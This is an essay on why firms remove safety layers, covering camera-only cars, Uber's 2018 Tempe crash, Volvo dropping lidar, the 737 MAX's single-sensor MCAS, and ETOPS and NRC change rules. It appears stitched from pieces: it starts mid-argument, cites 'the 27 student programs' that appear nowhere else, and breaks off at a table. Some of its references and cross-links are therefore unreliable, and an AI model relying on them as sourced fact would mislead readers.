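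Waymo itself cut the number of sensors by 42% in its sixth-generation system. The system has 13 cameras instead of 29, four lidars instead of five, and six radars, according to Highways News' *Waymo begins fully autonomous operations with sixth-generation Driver*. Waymo (2026) explains that a new 17-megapixel camera lets the car cover its surroundings with fewer cameras.

Waymo cut the number of cameras and lidars but kept all three types of sensor. Darkness and glare affect all of a car's cameras similarly, so a 29th camera adds little protection against them. Tesla had only one forward radar, so removing it eliminated a whole type of measurement.

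### When extra protection backfires

Sociologists and engineers were arguing about whether safety devices can cause accidents long before Tesla dropped radar. Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that warnings and safeguards make a system more complicated and so can create new kinds of accident. He thought the danger was greatest where parts interact in ways nobody foresees and failures spread quickly between them. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) repeats his example of the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where part of the core melted in 1966 after a piece of zirconium added as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant.

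Dulac and colleagues agree with Perrow about redundancy but not with his conclusion that accidents in such systems are inevitable. They consider redundancy one of the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe, and would rather eliminate the hazard or simplify the design. Removing radar doesn't eliminate any hazard on the road, such as a truck stopped in fog, so their preference for eliminating hazards doesn't support removing it.

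A camera-only car could reduce that hazard by slowing down. If its cameras can detect obstacles 50 metres ahead, and it reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared on a wet road, it can stop in time from about 45 mph. Slowing down is an alternative to radar as long as the software correctly estimates how far ahead the cameras can detect obstacles and the traffic behind slows down too.

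The political scientist Scott Sagan made a related argument about human guards in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). Many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites after the September 11 attacks, and Sagan warned that adding them could make the sites less secure.

One reason removing a sensor can make a car safer is that an extra part can introduce a fault that defeats all the others. For example, an additional guard might be working for the attackers. Institutional Investor relates that adding engines to an aircraft makes it less likely that all of them stop but more likely that one explodes and brings the plane down. In a car, the software that combines the sensor data is a likely place for such a fault, because data from every sensor passes through it.

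Sagan also warned of "social shirking", in which people do less because they expect others to cover for them, and of overcompensation, in which extra protection encourages people to take bigger risks. A driver who knows the car has radar may pay less attention in fog, and a robotaxi company may let its cars go faster in it. But removing the radar can have the same effect if drivers conclude that the cameras have improved enough to make it unnecessary.

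Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed how much Sagan's result depends on his assumptions. In Sagan's model of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If the site is safe whenever at least one guard succeeds, two guards are 84% effective, four are 76% effective and six are useless. Bunn instead assumed that each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15% of its current value. The force's overall effectiveness then reaches about 92% with five guards and declines only slowly after that. With a 5% reduction, overall effectiveness climbs to nearly 100%.

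No public data showed which version was right. Bunn also pointed out that a larger force can take precautions a small one can't, such as requiring two people for every critical task so that a single traitor can't cause a disaster. He recommended collecting data from the mock attacks that nuclear sites already stage.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a security system. The results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms, common faults and shirking, but not overcompensation. A simulation can show that backfiring is possible, but not how often it happens at real sites or in real cars.

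### What a firm would have to measure

Leaving aside any gain from freeing engineers' time, removing a radar reduces collisions only if its false alarms cause more of them than it prevents by detecting hazards the other sensors miss. NHTSA identified no collisions among about 25,900 reported incidents of unexpected braking in Teslas. If those incidents are typical, false braking leads to a collision less than about once in 8,600 times. If a missed hazard is assumed to lead to a collision half the time, a radar would have to cause more than 4,300 false alarms for every hazard that only it detects before removing it reduced collisions.

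The balance of benefit and harm could be different in a driverless car, because nobody is there to press the accelerator when it brakes unnecessarily. In cars with drivers, people may also switch off a protective system that gives frequent false alarms. A firm therefore needs its own counts of false alarms and of hazards that only that sensor detected, with the harm caused or prevented in each case, broken down by weather, light and speed.

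The firm also needs to know whether better sensor fusion would solve the problem. It can find out by checking whether each sensor's errors are as large as the software assumes, and how often the sensors are wrong together. If the software gives the radar too much weight, the firm can reduce it. If the radar makes the car brake for bridges, the firm can require the camera to confirm hazards when the weather is clear. Removing the radar is safer only if the car does better without it than with the best fusion the firm can realistically build and maintain.

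TechTalks reports that Karpathy showed Tesla's new vision network outperforming an older system that used cameras and radar. The software and the sensors had both changed, so Tesla's published comparison didn't test whether removing radar made the car safer. The improvement could have come entirely from the new network. A fair comparison would require training the new network twice, once with radar and once without, and running both versions on the same recordings.

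The effect of moving engineers' time from radar to vision is harder to measure, but that work makes cars safer only after the better vision software reaches them. Tesla's customers lost the radar before they received that software.

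## When do firms remove safety layers?

Firms tend to remove a safety layer when keeping it is a daily burden, the failures it catches are rare, and another layer, often a person, seems able to take over. The part's price alone is a poor predictor of removal, since some carmakers dropped lidar just as it was becoming cheap.

There are several explanations for why firms remove safety layers, and they lead to different predictions. The best documented case for testing them is Uber's self-driving test programme, which removed several layers before one of its cars killed a pedestrian in 2018.

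### Drift towards a boundary nobody can see

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes an organisation as moving within three boundaries, beyond which it goes bankrupt, overloads its staff or becomes unsafe. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, while workers find easier ways to do the job to avoid overload. Both tend to move the organisation towards the safety boundary.

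A firm can drift toward unsafe operation without anyone deciding that it should. People constantly try small variations in how they work and keep the ones that save money or effort. Safety campaigns counteract this drift, but Rasmussen thought they worked only while someone kept up the pressure.

Redundant layers make the drift harder to notice, because when one lapses the others still hold and nothing visible happens. Whether one department can safely drop its layer also depends on what other departments have dropped, which it may not know. Rasmussen's example is the car ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. People responsible for the ship's design, cargo, passenger numbers, berths and timetable had each tried to save money or time, and together they had left the ship unstable and its crew rushed. He argued that if the mistake that set off such an accident had been prevented, something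 else would have set it off later.

This story is easy to tell about almost any accident afterwards. Rasmussen's examples are all accidents, so they leave out firms that drifted for years without harm. But if the model is right, an investigator should find that several layers had weakened for unrelated reasons, and that the people who weakened each one assumed the others were intact.

Rasmussen doubted that wider safety margins would help much, because people adapt and use them up. He preferred to show people where the boundary of safe operation is. Keeping a running count of the problems that only a particular safety layer caught would help show this.

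### Who pays when the layer is missing

The economics of liability gives a more calculating explanation. A firm that cares only about money will keep a layer if:

cost of the layer < share of the harm the firm expects to pay × harm the layer prevents

Suppose a sensor costs $300 per car and prevents one serious crash for every 10,000 cars over their lifetimes, and that such a crash does $6 million of harm. The sensor prevents $600 of harm per car, so it is worth fitting. But a carmaker that expects to pay for only a third of the harm would avoid just $200 in payouts per car, less than the sensor's price, so it will leave the sensor out. A robotaxi company that expects to pay for nearly all the harm its cars cause will keep the sensor.

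A firm bears little of the cost of a crash when drivers or their insurers pay, when the firm would go bankrupt before paying in full, or when nobody can show that the missing safety layer caused the crash. This is especially hard to show for a sensor like radar, which might change a carmaker's total number of crashes by a few percent at most. A victim would need the car's internal data to argue that radar would have detected the hazard.

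This argument is weaker for removals. In American product liability cases, the injured person often has to show that a safer design was feasible, which is much easier if the manufacturer used to sell the same car with the extra sensor. Fear of lawsuits should therefore discourage firms more from removing a layer than from leaving it out in the first place. Firms also lose customers and permission to operate after a bad crash, which can cost far more than damages.

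### Shortages, nuisance and someone to blame

Some removals may be explainable without a theory about incentives. If a supplier fails or runs out of parts, the firm has to choose between shipping without the layer and not shipping. In other cases, the layer interferes with the main system, perhaps by raising false alarms, and the engineers switch it off to get their work done.

A firm may also feel free to remove equipment because a human will remain to take the blame. Rasmussen explains that written rules never fit every situation, so people routinely depart from them to get the job done, and after an accident it is easy to find someone who broke one. He notes that accident reviews often find human error decisive in 70% to 80% of accidents. If investigators usually look no further than the driver, the firm that removed the driver's backup faces fewer consequences for removing it.

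| Explanation | Layers that should go | What should bring them back |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | Several, for unrelated reasons | An accident, or a measurement that reveals the danger |
| Liability | Those that prevent harm that others pay for or can't trace | A change in who pays |
| Shortage | Whichever part has run out | A new supplier |
| Interference or false alarms | Those that disturb the main system | A technical fix |
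| Someone to blame | Equipment that backs up a human | Taking the human out as well |

The explanations can overlap, and all of them involve cost to some degree. The events that lead a firm to restore a layer are often more informative than its stated reason for removing it, because a firm can give any reason it likes.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing its software in the car, with one employee at the wheel. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents but doesn't regulate carmakers.

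The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet away, and its lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later. The software's classification of her changed between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber hadn't designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict that she was walking into the car's path. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact.

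The car then held off braking for one second. Uber had programmed this delay, which it called action suppression, because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the software didn't alert the operator when the delay began. By the time it ended, the car could no longer avoid the pedestrian within the braking limit Uber had set, and Uber's design didn't allow hard braking just to make a collision less severe. The car sounded an alert and started to plan a gentle slowdown 0.2 seconds before it hit her at 39 mph.

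The operator had been streaming a television show on a phone and had looked down for five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

### The second operator

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two employees in each self-driving test car. One sat at the wheel, ready to take over, and the other sat in the passenger seat with a laptop, following the car's path and noting anything unusual. In September and October, after fitting a tablet that made the notes easier to enter, Uber gave both jobs to the person at the wheel. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as Cruise, used two people per car.

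Uber told investigators that switching from two people per test car to one let it put more test cars on the road. The same staff could cover twice as many shifts, so the company could use the saving to do more testing instead of reducing its wage bill.

Uber replaced the note-taker in its test cars with a tablet, a change it could easily have thought of as automating some paperwork. According to the NTSB, the note-taker had also watched the road and served as a reminder to the driver to pay attention. The tablet did neither, and it gave the remaining operator a reason to look away from the road.

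Removing the second operator probably also weakened Uber's video monitoring. Uber had cameras pointed at its operators, but supervisors rarely checked the video and usually did so only after someone reported a possible violation. Uber encouraged operators to report one another, but once they worked alone, no colleague was in the car to see and report phone use.

Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber's few video checks caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. Uber retrained nine and fired the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed video of the operator in the Tempe crash, who had received an award for good performance in the last quarter of 2017.

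The NTSB didn't estimate the chance that a second operator would have prevented the crash. A second operator taking notes on a laptop could also have missed Herzberg, but they would probably have said something when the driver was watching a television show.

### Volvo's automatic brakes

The Volvo XC90 had factory-installed collision warning and automatic emergency braking systems that could detect pedestrians. Uber disabled both whenever its own software was driving. The companies gave two technical reasons. Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and were likely to interfere with each other, and the car's brake module had no rule for which system took priority if both sent braking commands.

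Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's path. The car missed her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The system braked 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact, which slowed the car enough for her to walk clear.

Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. The car was also travelling at about 43 or 44 mph, the upper limit for Volvo's system to respond to pedestrians. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model of car and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed a great deal before hitting it. This is much stronger evidence than there is for the second operator, because Thatcham repeated the event with the safety layer restored.

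Uber's own software was at best a partial replacement for Volvo's system. It braked less hard than Volvo's system could, waited a second before braking, and did not brake hard if a crash was unavoidable.

The interference was real but solvable. After the March 2018 crash, Uber moved its radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system takes priority. When testing resumed on 20 December 2018, Volvo's braking stayed on. If Uber had done this work before the crash, it wouldn't have had to choose between its own system and Volvo's.

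### The missing lidars

In the days after the crash, reporters paid a lot of attention to a different removal. Uber's earlier test cars, Ford Fusions, had seven lidars each, according to The Truth About Cars' *Is Uber Putting It in Reverse on Autonomous Vehicles?* (2018). The Volvo had one, on its roof. (The sources disagree about the other sensors. The article gives the Volvos ten radars and seven cameras, while the NTSB counted eight radars and eleven cameras used for driving.)

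Of the removals, the cut in lidars had the weakest connection to the crash, although it seemed the most suspicious at first. The NTSB did not blame the number of lidars in any of its findings. The car's single lidar detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact, and the radar detected her even earlier, so the car would have had enough time to stop if its software had identified her correctly. More lidars might have given the software a sharper outline of her and helped it classify her more consistently, but the NTSB reported no test of that.

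### What the investigators blamed

The NTSB criticised Uber for removing the second operator, for disabling Volvo's warning and braking without fully replacing them, and for a design that ruled out emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable. In each case, it concluded that Uber had increased the risk of testing on public roads, which is a weaker claim than saying the decision caused Herzberg's death.

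The formal statement of probable cause cites the operator's failure to watch the road. The contributing factors it lists are Uber's poor risk assessment and ineffective supervision, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired, and Arizona's weak oversight. The statement mentions none of the decisions described above. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

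The blame explanation predicts this outcome, but the outcome doesn't show that Uber planned on it. A better reason for Uber to keep a person at the wheel was that its software wasn't ready to drive alone. The operator's guilt also didn't protect the company from other losses. Uber stopped testing everywhere the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor ordered a suspension a week later. When Uber returned to public roads, it limited itself to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph.

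Rasmussen's model fits the Uber case best. Uber put fewer people in each car to get more testing done, switched off Volvo's automatic braking to avoid interference with its own system, and delayed its own system's braking because of false alarms. Supervisors didn't watch the videos of operators, which would have taken time. The software's designers relied on an alert operator in emergencies, while the operations side made it harder for the operator to stay alert.

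Uber had no safety division and no manager whose only job was to assess risk. The head of operations also had the duties of a safety manager, and Uber called the move to one operator per car an operational decision. The department that gained from running more cars was therefore also responsible for judging whether the change was safe.

Uber's experience on the road can't have given it much warning. Its cars had driven the 11.2-mile Tempe route about 50,000 times, or about 560,000 miles if they completed every loop. In 18 months of testing at all its sites, Uber had recorded 37 crashes and other incidents, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. Operators told investigators they often met people crossing outside crosswalks. Presumably the software had nearly always responded correctly, or an operator had taken over, or the pedestrian had moved out of the way.

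### Waymo's cheaper car

Waymo has cut sensors too, and has been open about wanting to save money. It described its sixth-generation system as "optimized for costs" in the headline of the announcement (Waymo, 2024). Waymo (2020) reported that it had already halved the cost of its sensors when it moved to the fifth generation.

Nearly all the sensors that Waymo dropped in the sixth generation were cameras, the type it had most of, and its technical case for using fewer is fairly convincing. If all 13 remaining cameras have the new 17-megapixel chip, together they record about as many pixels as 28 cameras of 8 megapixels, one of the lower resolutions that Waymo (2026) uses for comparison. But each camera now covers more of the view, so a dirty or broken one leaves a larger gap. Waymo has fitted cleaning systems and uses short-range lidars to cover some of the same area as the cameras.

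There is much less published evidence that the smaller set is as safe. In August 2024, Waymo said it was testing the new sensors on closed courses, in simulation and on public roads, and that they had covered thousands of real miles and millions of simulated ones. About 18 months later, it announced driverless operation, beginning with employees and their guests as passengers. Neither announcement compares what the two generations detect on the same roads, or reports how often one of the discarded cameras had been the only one with a clear view of a hazard. Waymo may well have those figures, since it can record data from its older cars and analyse it without some of the cameras.

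The liability explanation fits Waymo well. Waymo runs the cars itself, no one in them can be blamed for the driving, and every crash is publicly linked to its name, so it should remove a safety layer only where it expects to lose very little safety. But its case isn't enough to tell whether the reason is liability or engineering. An engineer who ignored lawsuits might make the same choice, because a car with no driver needs more backup from its sensors.

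### Volvo gives up lidar

In 2022, before unveiling the EX90, an electric SUV, Volvo Cars said its research indicated that adding lidar to an already safe car could reduce accidents with severe outcomes by up to 20% and improve overall crash avoidance by up to 9%. If lidar achieved the full 20% reduction, removing it would raise severe accidents by 25%, from 80 to 100 for example. Volvo was unusual in publishing any estimate of a safety layer's benefit before removing it.

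Volvo first made lidar optional on the EX90 and its sister car, the ES90, citing "limited supply of the lidar hardware", InsideEVs reported. About a week later, in November 2025, it dropped lidar completely from the 2026 model year. Volvo blamed its supplier, Luminar, for failing to meet its contract, according to Ismail (2025) in *Volvo Has Dropped Luminar and Lidar for 2026 Models*. Luminar was short of cash and cutting jobs at the time. Luminar disputed Volvo's decision and sued, according to Smy in *Volvo drops safety tech it said could reduce serious crashes*.

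Volvo now said that its cars could offer a high level of safety "with or without a lidar". This doesn't strictly contradict the earlier estimate, since a car can be very safe without lidar and still be safer with it. But Smy notes that Volvo didn't explain how removing the lidar would affect particular functions. The EX90 earned five stars from the European testing programme Euro NCAP that month, but a star rating is too coarse to confirm or refute a 20% difference in severe crashes.

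A supply problem explains when Volvo dropped lidar, but not why the company left it out afterward. Luminar wasn't the only lidar maker, and Ismail found no indication that Volvo was looking for another supplier. Changing suppliers would have meant new hardware in the roof and more software work, at a time when Volvo was trying to cut costs by sharing more parts with its parent company, Geely.

Volvo's later decisions suggest that it had lost interest in lidar altogether. By August 2026, it had abandoned its planned lidar functions and decided to phase out data collection from the lidars in cars it had already delivered (Ханас, 2026, *Новые электромобили Volvo будут выходить без иновационной опции*). Each Norwegian owner of a car with lidar would get 18,000 kroner in compensation (AutoTechInsight, *Volvo pays US$1,900 to Norwegian EX90, ES90 owners over lidar drop*).

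Ending the data collection could be a real loss because those cars carried lidar alongside cameras and radar on ordinary roads, and a firm needs that combination to count the hazards that only lidar detects. Volvo could have used the cars to check its figure of 20%. It may have done so privately, but it hasn't published a revised estimate.

### Did cheaper lidar bring it back?

If firms leave lidar out because of its price, they should include it once it is cheap. In the mid-2010s, a lidar for a test car could cost tens of thousands of dollars. By 2025, Chinese suppliers were offering units for ordinary cars at around $200. Waymo says that these savings helped it reduce the cost of its own lidars, and that affordable lidar increasingly appears in consumer vehicles.

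Some carmakers nevertheless dropped lidar while others added it. XPeng, a Chinese maker of electric cars, began to drop lidar in late 2024 in favour of a camera-based system, although lidar was cheapest in China. Volvo dropped it a year later. The American company Rivian announced in December 2025 that it would add lidar to its R2 SUV from late 2026.

Adoption is rising, as the cost explanation predicts, and Rivian's plan fits that explanation too. But the price of lidar units can't have been the main reason XPeng or Volvo gave up lidar when they did, unless they were tied to much more expensive units. Total cost could still have been the main reason, because cheaper units do little to reduce the engineering costs that Karpathy described at Tesla.

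These costs also make it harder to restore a sensor than to keep it. A company that has rebuilt its software around cameras has to collect new data and retrain its models before even a free lidar would be useful. As lidar prices fall, firms designing new systems are therefore likely to adopt it sooner than firms that have already removed it.

This is an imperfect test because price wasn't the only thing that changed. Lidar also got better as it got cheaper, and Chinese regulators tightened their supervision of driver assistance in 2025, which may have encouraged carmakers there to fit lidar regardless of price. A better test would be whether firms that had dropped lidar only because of its price started using it again once it cost $200.

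### What the cases have in common

In each well-documented case, the firm removed a safety layer while making another change to the product. Uber had a new tablet, Waymo had a new camera, and Volvo was moving to a new model year. A redesign is a natural time to remove a layer because the firm is already changing the hardware and has a new component that seems to make up for the loss. But combining the changes makes the effect of the removal hard to measure, as it did when Tesla dropped radar and changed its vision software at the same time.

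The companies that removed a whole safety layer, rather than just some duplicates, still had a person at the wheel. This was true of Uber, Volvo, XPeng, and Tesla when it removed radar. Waymo, which had no driver to fall back on, kept every type of sensor. This pattern is consistent with firms relying on humans as a free backup, but there are too few companies to rule out coincidence.

None of these firms published a count of how many problems only the removed layer had caught. Volvo came closest with its 2022 estimate, but it still removed the lidar.

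Rivian doesn't fit the pattern, because it planned to add a sensor to a car that still has a driver, despite facing the same cost pressure as its competitors. It may have been preparing for cars that drive without supervision or have wanted a selling point. Cruise doesn't fit easily either, because it was competing with Uber to develop robotaxis and also had to pay its operators, yet it kept two people in each car when Uber went down to one. Firms may be under pressure to save money in nearly every case where they remove a layer, but companies that kept the layer were under that pressure too.

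## What have aviation and nuclear power required before a layer is removed?

Before a firm removes a layer, aviation and nuclear regulators have generally required evidence that the system will be about as safe without it. Aviation regulators have let twin-engine airliners fly progressively further from land since 1985, but have so far refused to let one pilot fly an airliner alone in cruise. These rules protect people only when somebody recognises that a change removes a layer. The regulator's certification engineers missed such a change on the Boeing 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people.

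### How one sensor came to control the 737 MAX

In 2011 Boeing was losing ground to a more efficient Airbus and decided to put larger engines on its existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The engines had to sit higher and further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled with its nose up. To address this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically turns the horizontal stabilizer, a movable surface on the tail, to push the nose down. The fullest account is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after collecting about 600,000 pages of records.

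The first version of MCAS activated only if sensors registered both a high G-force and a high angle of attack, the angle at which the aircraft meets the oncoming air. A faulty angle-of-attack sensor couldn't trigger it in ordinary flight, because the G-force would be too low. MCAS could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees.

Test pilots then found that the aircraft also handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised its limit to 2.5 degrees. An aircraft slowing towards a stall isn't pulling high G-forces, so they could no longer be a condition for activating MCAS. That left the angle of attack as the main trigger, and MCAS read it from only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time, alternating between them from flight to flight.

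The G-force condition described the manoeuvre MCAS was for, and Boeing probably never thought of it as a safety layer. But it also blocked false activations, and it was lost as a side effect of expanding MCAS's role. Every aircraft already had a second sensor, so cost doesn't explain why MCAS ignored it. Boeing had also built a safer version of MCAS for a military tanker, the KC-46. That version used at least two sensors, acted only once per activation, and stopped if the pilot pulled back on the stick.

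### The pilots as the backup

Some Boeing engineers noticed the weakness. In December 2015 one asked by email, "Are we vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures?" The following June, an engineer asked what a faulty reading would do, and a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. At a meeting a week later, participants discussed false high readings, saw no need for a redesign, and decided against more flight tests.

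Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS movement as a runaway stabilizer, a familiar fault, and deal with it within four seconds. It therefore didn't rate the failure as hazardous enough to need a second sensor. A "catastrophic" rating would have called for one, because Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance says that no single part's failure should cause a catastrophe.

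Boeing had evidence against its assumption. In a simulator in 2012, one of its own test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond and found the result catastrophic. Boeing cited that finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The House committee found no sign that Boeing gave it to the FAA, and the chief project engineer said he had approved MCAS without knowing about the finding or the single sensor.

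### What Boeing told the FAA

In 2013 a group of Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to the Speed Trim System, which already moved the stabilizer automatically. They wrote in their minutes that calling it a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". Boeing wanted pilots of the older 737 to move to the MAX without simulator training, and a new function put that at risk.

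On 30 March 2016 the programme's leaders approved the more powerful MCAS. About three hours later Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed didn't know about the redesign, and the committee couldn't establish whether the pilot did.

Boeing maintains that it told the FAA many times about the wider operating range, and this is at least partly true. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that FAA staff involved in flight tests knew about the change, Courthouse News reported, but the certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training said they hadn't known. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) adds that Boeing never submitted certification documents on the modifications. The FAA first analyzed MCAS in detail itself in January 2019, after the first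 crash, according to The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS*.

By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. A later audit by the Department of Transportation OIG, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process. The required review had therefore been carried out but had missed serious safety problems.

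### The two crashes

On 29 October 2018 Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta with an angle-of-attack sensor that a repairer had miscalibrated. The sensor read too high, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots fought it. The aircraft hit the sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, false sensor data set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and all 157 people on board died.

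The bad sensor also triggered a burst of other cockpit alarms, which Boeing hadn't included when it tested how quickly pilots would react. An alert for disagreement between the two sensors might have helped, but on the MAX it worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display.

Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) reports that Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash, including reliance on one sensor, so removing the G-force condition can't have been the only cause. But an aircraft climbing normally doesn't pull high G-forces, so the first version of MCAS should have stayed inactive on both flights.

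In its review of the Boeing 737 MAX, the FAA (2020) listed MCAS's reliance on a single angle-of-attack sensor as the first safety issue. MCAS now uses both sensors, acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and leaves the pilots enough control to overcome it. An alert that warns pilots when the sensors disagree is now standard. The FAA also rejected Boeing's original reasoning by requiring that safe flight after a foreseeable stabilizer failure not depend on how fast the crew responds. The review took more than 22 months and over 60,000 hours of FAA staff time.

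### Two engines over the ocean

If a twin-engine airliner loses an engine over the ocean, it must reach an airport on the one that remains, whereas a four-engine airliner still has three. US rules therefore generally kept twins within 60 minutes of a suitable airport. In 1985 the FAA began to let airlines fly certain twins further from an airport, under a programme called Extended Range Operation with Two-Engine Airplanes, or ETOPS (FAA, 2003).

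The programme expanded in steps. The FAA's *AC 120-42B* lists earlier policies that it replaced, including one from 1994 for diversions of up to 138 minutes and one from 2000 for up to 207 minutes. At the shortest stage, 75 minutes, the FAA doesn't require a special design approval, but the aircraft and its engines must have enough favourable experience. For a design approval under the FAA's *Appendix K*, the world fleet must normally have run that combination of aircraft and engine for at least 250,000 engine-hours. The FAA can accept fewer if, for example, the engine has a record on another aircraft.

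The main measure is how often engines shut down in flight. The FAA sets a shutdown rate for the world fleet to maintain, and this rate becomes stricter as the permitted diversion gets longer. The last column of the table is a rough calculation of how often a twin-engine aircraft would lose both engines if they failed independently. It assumes the first engine stops at the furthest permitted point and uses a four-hour diversion for the last row.

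| Longest permitted diversion | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Double failures per billion flight-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes, at first | 0.05 | 10 |
| 120 minutes, after required fixes | 0.02 | 1.6 |
| 180 minutes (207 in the North Pacific) | 0.02 | 2.4 |
| Beyond 180 minutes | 0.01 | 0.8 |

For the 180-minute row, each engine shuts down once in 50,000 hours, so a twin-engine aircraft has a first shutdown about once in 25,000 flight-hours. The other engine then has a 3 in 50,000 chance of shutting down during the three-hour diversion. Multiplying the two gives 2.4 double shutdowns per billion flight-hours. The stricter limits on shutdowns roughly offset the longer diversion time.

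Airlines could not measure a rate that low directly, but they can count shutdowns of single engines. A fleet at the 180-minute limit would have about five of these in 250,000 engine-hours. The approval therefore depends on that count and on the assumption that the engines fail independently.

That assumption is the weak point, as it was for the 27 student programs. Contaminated fuel can stop both engines, and so can a mechanic who makes the same mistake on each. If an airline's engine shutdown rate over 12 months exceeds a threshold, the FAA requires a comprehensive review to find "common cause effects and systemic errors". The threshold is 0.05 per 1,000 engine-hours for diversions of up to 120 minutes and 0.03 for the next tier. The airline must report its corrective action, and the FAA must find it acceptable.

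A review is a sensible first response because a small fleet's shutdown rate can vary widely by chance. Ten twin-engine aircraft, each flying 4,000 hours a year, accumulate 80,000 engine-hours. If their true rate is 0.02, they still have about a one-in-five chance of three or more shutdowns in a year, enough to exceed 0.03. If approval were revoked automatically, many airlines would lose it because of bad luck.

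Longer diversions also make other equipment matter more. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) justifies its rules partly by the risks of running out of fuel, losing cabin pressure, and having a fire in the cargo hold. A fire-suppression system that lasts two hours is enough only if an airport is less than two hours away. Reliable engines don't make the system last longer, so the approval has to cover everything the longer flight depends on.

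### What a nuclear plant may change without asking

Nuclear plant owners replace parts and rewrite procedures all the time, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) couldn't approve every change first. Under a federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.59, an owner may make a change without NRC approval if it doesn't alter the plant's technical specifications (the binding operating limits in its licence) and the answer to each of eight questions is no.

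Four of the questions are about whether the change would cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident already covered by the plant's safety analysis, the likelihood that important equipment malfunctions, or the consequences of either. Two are about whether the change makes possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a result the analysis hasn't considered. The other two are about whether it exceeds or alters a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material, and whether it departs from the established method of analysis.

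If the answer to any question is yes, the owner needs the NRC's approval. The novelty questions are valuable because an engineer can answer them without estimating a probability. Anyone asking them about the 2016 MCAS redesign would have had to consider what a false activation could do with four times the stabilizer movement.

The rule's main weakness is that the owner answers the questions itself. The owner must keep written evaluations and report its changes to the NRC at least every two years, so an inspector can find a bad answer later. But Boeing's engineers also discussed their change and wrote down a wrong conclusion.

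### A change that passes on risk and still fails

When a change does need approval, the owner can support it with a probabilistic risk assessment, a model of the ways the reactor core could be damaged that adds up their probabilities. The NRC's regulatory guide *RG 1.174, Rev. 3* explains how the agency weighs the results.

Under the NRC's guide, an increase of less than one in a million per year in the chance of core damage counts as very small and is normally acceptable. An increase of between one and ten in a million may be acceptable if the plant's total stays below 100 in a million. The NRC wouldn't normally consider a larger increase. The limits are ten times lower for a large early release of radioactive material, which could harm people before they evacuate.

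Besides meeting these limits, the change must comply with existing regulations, keep adequate safety margins, and come with a plan to monitor its effects. It must also preserve defence in depth, meaning several separate protections, so that safety doesn't rest on any one of them. The NRC expanded its guidance on defence in depth in the current revision, according to its notice of issue, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions*.

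An invented example shows why the two tests can disagree. Suppose a plant has a long loss of grid power once every 50 years, and both of its emergency diesel generators fail in one of every 2,000 such outages. That leaves the plant without power ten times in a million years. A pump driven by the reactor's steam can still cool the core, but it fails one time in 20. The owner wants to replace this pump with a portable one that workers would connect by hand, and its analysts expect this backup to fail one time in ten.

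| Option | Core damage per million years | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the steam-driven pump | 0.5 | none |
| Portable pump, fails 1 time in 10 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Portable pump, fails 1 time in 2 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| No replacement | 10.0 | 9.5 |

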